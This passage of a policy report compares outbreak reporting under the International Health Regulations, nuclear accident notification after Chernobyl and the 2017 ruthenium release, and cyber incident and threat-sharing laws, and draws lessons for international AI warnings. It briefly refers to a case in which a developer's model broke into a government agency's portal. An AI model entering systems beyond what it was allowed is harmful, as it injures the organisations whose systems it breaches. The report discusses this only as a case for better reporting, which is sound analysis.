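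Unwillingness to report an outbreak can come from lower officials as well as from ministers weighing trade losses. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) asked field epidemiologists what holds reports back below the national level. They named too few staff and poor diagnostics, but also political and bureaucratic obstacles. News of an outbreak can stall in a province before it reaches the national focal point. In India, officials once reported a cholera outbreak as gastroenteritis, according to U4, a centre that studies corruption.

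Rich democracies sometimes report outbreaks late too. *Factors influencing the timeliness of reporting highly pathogenic avian influenza outbreaks* (2026) examined 12,166 European bird flu reports from 2006 to 2023. Governments reported 74% of the outbreaks within a week of their suspected start, but 10% took more than 45 days and 1% took more than 163. Reporting speed differed a lot between countries. It also varied with the day of the week, which looks more like office routine than concealment. An alliance of democracies should expect similar delays even if its members trust one another completely.

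Faster detection can still come too late to stop an outbreak from spreading. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* reviewed the 2009 influenza pandemic and judged that faster testing of samples from California could have advanced the global alert by about a week, to 18 April. By then the virus had already spread through Mexico and the United States. The paper also found that no single Mexican or American finding was exceptional, and that recognition could have taken longer without communication between countries. This supports sharing weak signals even when neither country could justify an alarm on its own.

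### The first weeks of COVID-19

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up at its members' request, reconstructed how the outbreak came to light in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021). Doctors in Wuhan noticed patients with an unexplained pneumonia in December 2019. On 30 December the city's health commission sent two urgent notices to hospitals, and one leaked. By the next day a Chinese news site had reported it, and ProMED, an international mailing list on outbreaks, had shared a translation. The commission then published a bulletin about 27 cases. The WHO learned of the outbreak from these public sources on 31 December, before Beijing had formally notified it.

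On 1 January the WHO asked China to verify the reports. China replied on 3 January, later than the 24 hours the Regulations allow, with information on 44 cases. The WHO alerted all governments on 5 January. The unofficial route made this process much faster than for SARS, which took 87 days.

The next steps were slower. Chinese authorities did not publicly confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether to declare an international emergency, and the WHO declared one on 30 January. The Panel thought the WHO could have done so at least a week earlier. It also criticized governments elsewhere, many of which waited through February to see what would happen despite the warning.

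Both kinds of failure occurred in Wuhan. No existing test could identify the virus, and it takes time to establish how a new disease spreads. But the police also reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat, and officials replied late to the WHO even though they already had the information. The Panel recommended that the WHO be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks immediately, without the government's approval. It did not think faster notices would be enough, because most countries had done little in response to the one they received.

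### What happened to those who reported

South Africa complied with the Regulations when its scientists and colleagues in Botswana found a heavily mutated coronavirus variant in samples from November 2021. The South African government told the WHO on 24 November and the public on the 25th. That evening Britain announced a halt to flights from six southern African countries. The next day the WHO named the variant Omicron, and the United States announced restrictions on travel from eight countries in the region. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in genetic sequencing.

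The bans had some justification, because nobody yet knew how dangerous Omicron was or how well vaccines would work, and a government could reasonably want a few weeks to prepare its hospitals. But they targeted the countries that had looked for the variant, when it had already spread elsewhere. Dutch laboratories soon found it in samples from 19 and 23 November, before South Africa had reported it. The bans also threatened the sequencing work that had produced the warning. Tulio de Oliveira, who led that work in South Africa, said that cancelled flights could leave his laboratories without chemicals. Britain lifted its restrictions in mid-December and the United States at the end of the month. In the model's terms, South Africa received a large S and very little H.

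In the Ebola epidemic of 2026, a country that reported its cases again faced travel restrictions. The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared the outbreak on 15 May, and Uganda soon found cases that had crossed the border. By 6 June Uganda had 19 confirmed cases, including two deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Several countries, including the United States, restricted air travel, which Uganda called unfair, according to BSS's *Uganda slams 'unfair' Ebola air travel restrictions* (2026). allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026) reports that Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the WHO, urged them to reconsider because Uganda was reporting openly and the restrictions hurt its economy while doing little to stop the disease. He had no power to do more than ask. Uganda's outbreak ended in August with 20 confirmed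 cases.

Uganda also restricted others. In June, Tedros asked it to reconsider closing its border with the DRC, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Uganda should reconsider Congo border closure over Ebola* (2026). In October, Uganda barred anyone who had been in the DRC from passing through the country, after two travellers crossed Uganda and tested positive in Nigeria and Kenya. The health ministry threatened to prosecute people who entered by unauthorised routes, according to Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026). Uganda imposed these restrictions just after protesting against restrictions on itself. Incentives probably explain this better than hypocrisy does, because a government that closes its border gets the protection for itself, while the damage to future reporting affects every country.

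The DRC reported late mainly because it detected the outbreak late. The first infections probably occurred well before the declaration. *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (allAfrica, 2026), which also criticises the official response, suggests the gap was perhaps months. The count of 515 confirmed cases only three weeks after the declaration also suggests late detection. WHO's October bulletin still described delays in identifying patients, with 264 of the 372 most recent deaths having happened outside treatment centres. By 17 November, the epidemic had passed 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths (WHO, 2026). Changing trade rules or penalties would not have led the DRC to report sooner, because nobody had diagnosed the early infections.

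### The amended Regulations without the United States

Governments adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations in June 2024. The amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. They added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and require each country to have a national authority that coordinates the work domestically. Governments now "should", rather than "may", consult the WHO early. The WHO likewise now "should", rather than "may", warn other countries when a government refuses its help and the danger is great enough.

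The largest change is that the WHO must now work to remove barriers to fair access to vaccines, medicines and tests once it has declared an international emergency. This raises H, though less reliably than the meningitis scheme did, because the help depends on a declaration and a country that reports a small outbreak early may never qualify. The amendments set no penalty for hiding an outbreak. The Independent Panel had recommended letting the WHO publish information freely, but it must still consult the affected government first.

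The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline for most countries. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the amendments threatened American sovereignty. President Trump had ordered the country's withdrawal from the WHO on his first day back in office, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The United States was therefore no longer a member when Tedros appealed to its government on Uganda's behalf that June. Three years earlier, American negotiators had been among those seeking a firm 48-hour limit on assessments.

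## How nuclear accident warnings work, and when they fail

A large nuclear accident is much harder to hide than a disease outbreak, because the wind carries radioactive material abroad, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it. A government can often deny an outbreak for weeks because other countries have no patients to examine. The main international warning treaty, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, was adopted after the Chernobyl accident, which Swedish instruments detected before the Soviet government announced it.

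### Chernobyl from Moscow and from Stockholm

Reactor No. 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. The first accounts to reach Moscow were badly wrong. In *Urgent Report*, Makukhin (1986), the first deputy energy minister, wrote that the fire was out, staff were cooling the core and health officials saw no need to evacuate Pripyat, the city next to the plant. According to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection of declassified documents, the plant's director had also told his superiors that the reactor was undamaged. The leadership soon learned that the accident was far worse than reported and ordered Pripyat's evacuation.

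By Monday the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, knew that the radiation was spreading but not how far. In the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* (1986), a nearly verbatim record, one official said the cloud had spread 60 kilometres. The prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, replied that it had reached Vilnius, in Soviet Lithuania, the day before. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted a quick statement, and Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, said that "the Americans will notice the fact of the explosion" anyway. Andrei Gromyko suggested giving special information to friendly countries because they bought Soviet reactor equipment. Gorbachev answered that the Soviet public came first, and nobody in the record proposed warning the countries in the cloud's path.

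The state news agency, TASS, published a statement that evening, almost three days after the explosion. In the passage quoted by UPI (1986), TASS reported that one reactor was damaged, aid was reaching those affected and the government had set up a commission, but gave no radiation levels or forecast of where the cloud would go. The White House said the Soviet Union had apparently not told the United States about the accident through diplomatic channels. The next morning, according to *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes* (Vorotnikov, 1986), the Politburo heard that the situation was "catastrophic" and the reactor practically destroyed.

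Sweden had already worked out most of this itself. *Monitoring the fallout*, by Jensen and Lindhe, describes how a monitor at the Forsmark nuclear plant found radioactivity during the morning shift on 28 April. The plant's operators suspected their own reactors and evacuated some of the staff. According to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986), the institute heard from Forsmark at around 10 am and assembled its emergency team at 10.30. A research centre 200 kilometres down the coast then reported abnormal levels too, and Finland and Denmark confirmed that they had also measured them.

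At 12.15 the institute's colleagues in defence research joined in. They ran a network of air samplers that Sweden had built to detect secret nuclear weapons tests. The mix of radioactive substances in the latest Stockholm sample showed that there had been a reactor accident, and weather data showed that the air had come from the western Soviet Union. By about 1 pm, three hours after the investigation began, they had a list of five candidate sites, including Chernobyl.

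The Swedes could have started a day earlier, because some of their permanent radiation stations had recorded rising levels on 27 April. The institute began collecting the stations' data systematically only after the call from Forsmark. OpenAI made a similar mistake in the Medicare case by not checking its own records.

Once Sweden detected the fallout, it could protect its milk by keeping cows indoors where levels on the grass were too high. But the Swedes could not determine from these measurements whether the reactor was still burning or how much more radiation to expect, and a second cloud reached the south of the country in May. Foreign measurements also did little to help people living near the plant. On 8 May the Soviet health ministry raised the permitted exposure for the population tenfold. The journalist Alla Yaroshinskaya, who copied the secret minutes in 1991, believes this explains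 why hospitals suddenly discharged thousands of patients.

### What the Convention requires

The member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power, adopted the treaty on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion. It took effect on 27 October, thirty days after the third state agreed to be bound, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). Revising the International Health Regulations took ten years. The nuclear negotiators probably moved faster because they left the hardest questions open.

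The first article of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) covers reactors "wherever located", fuel plants, waste sites, the transport of nuclear material, and radioactive sources in medicine, industry and satellites. The convention requires notice of an accident involving any of these if it releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material has crossed or could cross a border in a way that could matter for safety in another country.

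The text does not define how much radiation matters for safety, so the government of the country where an accident happens is the first to judge whether it could harm other countries. The duty to notify does not cover near misses. Even the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 would probably not have required a notice, because so little radiation escaped.

Once the duty applies, the government must notify the IAEA and countries that may be affected "forthwith". It can contact those countries directly or through the IAEA. The treaty sets no deadline in hours, which leaves room for both caution and stalling. But the duty begins with the accident, whereas the 24-hour limit in the health regulations starts only when officials finish their assessment.

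The best part of the design is that it splits the notice in two. The first message needs only the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. Details follow "promptly":

- the plant or activity involved
- the cause, even if officials are only assuming it
- what has escaped, how much and at what height
- weather and water conditions
- radiation measurements
- protective measures outside the site
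- how the accident and the release will probably develop

Governments need to report only the information they have at the time, but they must add to it at suitable intervals. OpenAI could have sent the Medicare agency a first message of this kind. The forecast is especially valuable because Swedish instruments could not provide one in 1986. Receiving governments may use the details freely unless the sender gives them in confidence, and they can ask for more.

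The list of facilities and activities does not include weapons. Under Article 3, governments "may" report other nuclear accidents but do not have to, although the five recognised nuclear-weapon states declared that they would report accidents with weapons too. An AI agreement will probably need a similar exception for military systems if countries that have them are to join.

Enforcement is weak. A dispute can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a government can opt out of both when it joins, and the treaty sets no penalty for failing to report an accident. Under Article 8, a country that has no nuclear activities of its own and borders a nuclear state outside the treaty can ask the IAEA to study how to set up a radiation monitoring system. Such a system would help it detect accidents that its neighbour has not promised to report.

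### Contact points, severity ratings and the European system

Each country names a contact point that must be reachable at all times, and the IAEA keeps one too. The IAEA passes a first notice to all its members and supplies the details to those that ask.

Messages now travel through a secure website called USIE. World Nuclear News' *New IAEA system to streamline communications* reports that the IAEA launched it in June 2011, during the response to the Fukushima accident in Japan, to replace two separate systems. More than 1,400 people from over 150 countries and 19 international organisations have accounts, according to the IAEA's *USIE 20 Years of 24/7 Secure Nuclear and Radiological Emergency Communication*. Governments choose these users by role, and the site encrypts what they exchange. HSToday describes another IAEA system, IRMIS, which collects radiation readings that countries share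 voluntarily.

The arrangement can work quickly. After a magnitude 7.6 earthquake hit Japan's Ishikawa prefecture on 1 January 2024, the IAEA heard through USIE in just over an hour that six nuclear plants might have been affected, according to Energy Jobline. Japan sent the warning before it knew whether there was any damage, and later confirmed that all its plants were operating normally. This was an easy case, though, because everyone knew about the earthquake and Japan would have looked worse if it had not reported.

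Japan told the IAEA about the Fukushima emergency on 11 March 2011, the day of the tsunami, but took a month to settle on how severe it was. Governments rate severity on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from 1 to 7, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The country where the accident happens assigns the rating. Japan's regulator chose level 4 on 12 March, level 5 on 18 March and level 7, the same as Chernobyl, on 12 April. The French regulator had publicly put the accident at level 6 by 15 March.

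Japan could have given the low early ratings without hiding anything. The tsunami had knocked out power and many instruments at the plant, and a rating at the top of the scale depends on an estimate of how much radioactive material has escaped. A severity scale is therefore more useful for explaining an event to the public than for deciding whether to tell an ally. If countries agreed to send AI warnings only above a certain severity level, they could underrate a serious incident and fail to send an early warning, because they would make the first estimate when the evidence was weakest.

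Allies also responded differently to the accident. Japan had ordered people within 20 kilometres to leave, while the United States advised its citizens to stay 80 kilometres away. Prompt notice did not settle which distance was right. Similarly, Britain and the United States still had different timetables after the shared warning about cryptography in late 2026.

The European Community added its own system, ECURIE, under the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 14 December 1987*. ECURIE improves on the Convention in what triggers a warning and in what receiving governments must do in return.

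| | Convention | ECURIE |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that may cross a border and could matter for another country's safety | A government's own decision to take widespread measures to protect its public |
| First recipients | The IAEA and countries that may be affected | The European Commission and member states likely to be affected |
| Who informs the rest | The IAEA | The Commission |
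| What recipients must send back | Nothing | Their protective measures and their radiation readings |

ECURIE's trigger is hard to dispute, because a government that is moving its own people out of danger cannot easily argue that there is nothing to report. It also does not have to estimate the effect on other countries first. If the rule had applied to the Soviet Union, the evacuation of Pripyat on 27 April would have required a notice about a day before TASS published anything. The rule would not have helped on the 26th, when health officials still thought no evacuation was necessary. The decision partly addresses this by asking governments to announce such measures in advance whenever possible.

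The same rule would suit AI well. If a home government tells its own agencies to disconnect a system or replace some software because of an AI danger, it could tell its allies at the same time. The rule would need a separate trigger for findings the government has not yet acted on.

The European Commission's *European Community Urgent Radiological Information Exchange (ECURIE)* explains that countries can also use the platform for urgent news of other events that might have radiological consequences. Membership extends beyond the EU, and in 2018 it included Norway, Switzerland and North Macedonia, according to De Cort's *The European Radiological Data Exchange Platform* (2018).

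War has exposed another gap in the Convention, which places the duty to report on the state with "jurisdiction or control" over a plant. At Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine has jurisdiction, but Russia has had control since its troops seized the plant in March 2022. Ukraine kept reporting to the IAEA but said Russian forces had cut some of the site's phone and internet connections. In September 2022 the IAEA stationed its own experts there so it no longer had to rely on either side. A stolen AI model would raise a similar problem, since the developer's government would have jurisdiction over the company but no control over the copy.

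### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

On 2 October 2017, a laboratory in Italy told colleagues abroad that it had found ruthenium-106 in the air over Milan. Ruthenium-106 is a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission not normally present in the atmosphere. The laboratory shared the finding through the Ring of Five, an informal network that scientists from five countries founded in the mid-1980s. The network now links laboratories in 22 countries. Czech, Austrian and Norwegian laboratories reported ruthenium-106 later the same day, and national authorities began publishing notices within two days.

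*Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs what followed. On 7 October the IAEA asked all 43 of its European member states for readings and possible sources. All of them sent data, but none declared an accident or said it knew of a source. On 9 October authorities in two Russian regions ruled out a release there, but in November Russia's weather service said it had measured ruthenium in the southern Urals in late September. Mayak, a large nuclear complex in that area, immediately denied being the source.

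Scientists then narrowed down the source from more than 1,100 air measurements and about 200 samples of fallout. They ruled out a reactor accident, which would have released many other substances. A burning satellite was also very unlikely, because the air held less ruthenium at high altitude than near the ground and no space agency was missing a satellite. The highest reading came from Romania, but the cloud was about as wide as the country when it arrived, so it must have started far away. Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* explains that Romania had several dozen stations measuring several times a day, while most European sites measured weekly. Those frequent readings let scientists follow the cloud westward.

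Wind calculations traced the ruthenium back to the area around Mayak on 25 and 26 September. It had left a reactor only about two years earlier, whereas fuel is usually older when it is reprocessed. Masson and colleagues suggest that Mayak may have been using recently used fuel to make a powerful radioactive source for a physics experiment in Italy. They estimate the release at 250 terabecquerels, several hundred times as much ruthenium as an explosion at another Russian reprocessing plant released in 1993. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020) found that the stable isotopes of ruthenium on air filters were consistent with civilian nuclear work.

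Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company that runs Mayak, has never accepted this. It argued in World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release* that a leak of that size would have set off alarms, and that an independent laboratory had tested 250 Mayak workers without finding excess exposure. An international inquiry that Russia set up ended in 2018 without identifying a source. The evidence that the release came from the southern Urals is strong, but the case against Mayak itself is more circumstantial. A French group found raised ruthenium in only one of eight soil samples from around the site, and Masson and colleagues say this result does not settle the matter.

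Even if Mayak was the source, Russia could argue that it did not have to notify anyone, because the levels over Europe were harmless and the Convention applies only when a release could matter for another country's safety. The countries that measured the cloud still wanted to know whether more was coming. If the duty to notify depends on harm abroad, a country can stay silent about events that worry its neighbours.

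Both at Chernobyl and in 2017, foreign instruments made it pointless to deny that a large release had happened. In terms of the outbreak reporting model, being found out was almost certain, and Dobrynin's remark suggests that at least one Soviet leader saw this. In 2017, however, the responsible operator did not have to admit anything, and nobody could prove beyond dispute who it was. The alert also came about a week after the probable release, partly because many laboratories change their air filters only once a week.

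Few AI events leave even that much evidence in another country. An agent that enters a foreign computer may leave a trace in the computer's records, but the owner can overlook it, as Services Australia did. When a laboratory finds that a model has a dangerous capability, the finding leaves no trace outside the laboratory. Allies can detect some capabilities by testing models themselves, but they will learn of most findings only if somebody chooses, or is obliged, to tell them.

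### What operators tell each other in private

Near misses at nuclear plants have the same problem, because no instrument abroad can detect an accident that almost happened. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut off emergency cooling water. They recovered in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, warned colleagues that operators elsewhere might make the same mistake, but the company did not warn its other customers. Eighteen months later operators at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same company, made that mistake, and about half the core melted.

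American power companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Roughly every two years it sends a team, including staff from other companies, to inspect each plant and grade it from 1 to 5. The reports are confidential so that plant workers can be frank, but the chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting. INPO also circulates lessons from equipment failures and mistakes. After Chernobyl, operators founded a worldwide counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), at a 1989 meeting in Moscow. Soviet and Western operators agreed to visit each other's plants while their governments were still Cold War rivals.

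Companies take part because one operator's accident hurts all of them. After Three Mile Island, every American plant faced tougher regulation and a more hostile public. American law also requires the owners of all reactors to contribute if the damage from an accident at any one plant exceeds that plant's own insurance. The industry's mutual insurer, whose members pay for one another's losses, considers INPO's grades when setting premiums, so a company with a poor grade pays more even if the public never learns of the grade.

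Unplanned reactor shutdowns in the United States fell sharply over the following two decades. INPO's contribution is hard to separate from that of the government regulator, which became stricter over the same period. Confidential review can miss serious problems. INPO had been evaluating Davis-Besse, the plant with the 1977 near miss, for two decades when workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

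In exchange for this candour, the public is told less. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, went to court to obtain INPO reports that the regulator held. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could keep them secret, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them. People living near a plant therefore could not see what its owner's competitors and insurer knew about its safety, and had to trust the regulator to act on the reports.

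The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement resembles an early INPO, without the inspections, the grades or the insurer. Copying those features would be worthwhile, especially for near misses, but competition gives AI companies a reason to withhold information that American power companies mostly lacked in 1979, when they served separate regions and rarely competed for customers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell similar products to the same buyers, so a frank account of a failed safety test could help a rival as much as it helps safety. A private group of developers would also leave allied governments as uninformed as the people living near nuclear plants, unless its rules required members to report serious findings to those governments.

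## What cyber threat sharing shows about speed and legal protection

In cyber defence, as in AI, private companies hold most of the evidence. They run most of the networks that attackers break into, and they write the software whose flaws attackers exploit. Governments have tried for years to obtain this evidence quickly, using legal deadlines, promises of protection and appeals to the common interest. The information travels in three separate flows, which people often group together as "information sharing".

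| Flow | Who tells whom | What they tell | Why they do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | A victim tells a regulator or national response team | Something has gone wrong | The law requires it by a deadline |
| Threat data | Members of a scheme tell one another | Technical traces of attacks | They choose to, with legal protection |
| Flaw disclosure | A researcher tells the software's maker | A weakness that has no fix yet | Professional custom, sometimes a reward |

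Different kinds of cyber threat information need different sharing rules. Defenders should share the internet address of an attacker's server as widely as they can, but very few people should know about a software flaw until there is a fix. Incident reports can embarrass the victim, so companies care a great deal about who will read them.

### Incident reports in stages

The European Union has two laws with staged deadlines for reporting. The NIS2 directive of 2022 covers mostly medium-sized and large organisations in fields such as energy, health, transport and digital services. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers companies that make software or connected devices.

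| | NIS2 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A significant incident | A flaw that attackers are already using, or a severe incident affecting a product's security |
| Within 24 hours | Early warning | Early warning |
| Within 72 hours | First assessment of severity and impact | General information about the flaw or incident and any remedies |
| Final report | One month after the 72-hour report | For a flaw, 14 days after a fix or workaround is available; for an incident, one month after the 72-hour report |

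The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines both start when the organisation becomes aware of the incident. The early warning under NIS2 can be very short, but the organisation has to indicate whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The national response team should reply within 24 hours if possible, and give guidance if the organisation asks for it. If the incident affects another EU country, officials must inform that country and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

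Under NIS2, notifying must not in itself increase an organisation's liability, but a regulator can still punish poor security that the report reveals. Australia has not yet worked out a similar distinction between reporting and the conduct reported for its planned AI law.

Staged reporting removes the main excuse for delay in the Medicare case, which was that the facts still needed checking. It also addresses most of the Frontier Model Forum's objection to deadlines, because the full analysis is due weeks after the early warning. The drawback is that some early warnings will be false alarms.

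There is little evidence yet on whether staged deadlines make warnings faster. Most EU countries missed the October 2024 deadline for writing NIS2 into national law. Manufacturers have had to report under the Cyber Resilience Act only since 11 September 2026.

The United States has moved more slowly. In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which leaves the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write the detailed rule. Organisations that run critical infrastructure would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule, then missed the September 2026 target reported in Nextgov/FCW's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The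 rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

Industry objections account for part of the delay. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes complaints that the proposed rule covered too many companies, would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents and would collect sensitive information from victims. Companies also said that CISA had done too little to align the rule with existing ones. In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CISA, counted 45 federal reporting requirements run by 22 agencies. *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), a blog post from the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, explains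 that a utility may have to report one incident to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross says officials have paid "a lot of attention" to this problem in the final rule, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

Europe has the same problem, since one attack can require reports under both NIS2 and data protection law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for such reports, which is a sensible way to reduce duplication because several offices can read one form. Diverting people from the response is harder to avoid, because on the first day those who know most about the attack are also trying to stop it, and every question on a form takes some of their time.

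A short first message reduces that burden. In the voluntary form it introduced in November 2026, CISA asks for more detail than in the old one, including what the attackers did at each step. Mascellino reports that CISA wants better data so it can link incidents that would otherwise look unrelated. This is a good reason to collect the detail, but most of it could wait for a second report.

The three laws would probably not have required anyone to report the Medicare breach. NIS2 and CIRCIA require the organisation that suffers an incident to report it, but Services Australia did not know that it had suffered one. OpenAI knew, but its own systems had not been attacked. The weakness was in the agency's portal rather than in an OpenAI product, so the Cyber Resilience Act would not clearly have applied either. A government that copied a cyber reporting law for AI would therefore miss cases in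 which a developer's model broke into another organisation's systems.

### Threat data and the 2015 Act

In the second flow, companies and governments exchange *indicators*, technical traces of an attack such as an internet address or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. The main American law behind these exchanges is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust lawsuits, when they share indicators with the federal government or one another, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). According to Inside Privacy, the law also limits disclosure under freedom of information law and lets companies share indicators without giving up certain legal privileges. Companies must remove personal information unrelated to the threat before sharing.

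The Act also led to Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free hub that CISA has run since 2016. Members' computers send indicators to the hub, which removes the sender's name and passes them on in real time. Foreign governments and companies can take part too. DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives the programme's size over time:

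| Year | Participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The volume of shared indicators depends heavily on a few members. It collapsed in 2022 because one federal agency, which had been supplying about 9 million indicators, stopped taking part. It recovered in 2024 because a private cybersecurity platform joined.

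The recovery is also smaller than it looks. The 2024 total adds the collection for federal agencies to the collection for all members. The platform supplied about 4.4 million indicators to each, or 83% of the first and 89% of the second, so the total probably counts most of them twice. Without the platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

The quality of the shared information has also been a problem. The inspector general's 2022 audit found that most indicators "did not contain enough contextual information to help decision makers take action", according to Defense One (2022). An internet address is of little use to a receiver who does not know who used it, when, and against what kind of target.

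CISA has since added a score that helps members decide which indicators to trust. But members told the agency that they still struggled to pick out the indicators relevant to their industry, and that this bothered them more than the number they received. In its latest audit, the DHS Office of Inspector General asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied. All ten were private organisations that found AIS useful, but participants who reply to an auditor about a voluntary system are probably among its keener users.

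Other audits were more favorable. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), from the US Congress's audit office, concluded that the Act had contributed positively to sharing. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) found that sharing had improved and that agencies generally did it in a timely and adequate way. These findings cover whether agencies followed the law and passed data on, not how many attacks the data prevented. CISA stopped sharing classified indicators with a small number of companies after deciding that the results did not justify the cost. It sent them 2,315 indicators in 2023 and none in 2024.

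AI warnings will be far fewer than cyber indicators, and a person will have to read each one. A designer should borrow very little from AIS beyond its staffed hub and its practice of removing names, and should judge the AI reporting system by what recipients do with its warnings.

### What happened when the protection lapsed

The 2015 Act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress restored it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*). Since then it has depended on short extensions in funding bills, with gaps between some of them. Matishak (2026) reports in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that it has lapsed "a handful of times" in two years. The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing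 law*).

The protections have wide support. The White House has pushed for a ten-year renewal, and banks, utilities and other industries want one that lasts through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). But Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has refused to let a long renewal through unless it also bars the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

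The public evidence on how much sharing fell during the first, six-week lapse consists of statements rather than measurements. About a month in, a senior CISA official, Nick Andersen, said that sharing was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing 'holding steady' despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). The security company Halcyon told MeriTalk that it would act as though the protections still applied, because it expected Congress to renew them. A year later Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share.

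These accounts agree, but the first lapse was a weak test of whether legal protection matters. It was short, and companies had reason to think Congress would restore the law, perhaps retroactively. It also fell during a government shutdown, so any change in sharing would be hard to attribute to the lapse. The latest audits cover only 2023 and 2024, before the lapse.

AIS lost almost two thirds of its participants between 2020 and 2024, while the Act was fully in force. Legal protection evidently did not give companies enough reason to take part when the data they got back were hard to use. Andersen described the cooperation that survived the lapse as "relationship-based", which suggests that companies already sharing will tolerate some legal risk. Newcomers probably need more reassurance, and nearly all members of an AI scheme would be new to sharing. A safe harbour for AI developers should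 therefore be permanent, or at least last longer than a government funding bill.

Daniel thinks the Act's definitions could already be read to cover much of what AI companies need to share. But he wants Congress to add other threats, such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

### Flaws that have no fix yet

In the third flow, speed can do harm. Under *coordinated disclosure*, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and both keep quiet until a fix is ready, a period called an embargo. The researcher usually sets a deadline so that the maker cannot stall. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws, normally allows 90 days. The maker then releases the fix and tells the public. Users need to install it quickly, because attackers can compare the old and new code to work out what was wrong.

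Advances in AI can turn an old, apparently harmless finding into an urgent one. In 2024, researchers found several bugs in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. The bugs seemed impossible to exploit, and nobody fixed them, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). In 2026, another group used AI tools to build attacks that exploited them. Whoever keeps such findings should therefore check them again when stronger models arrive.

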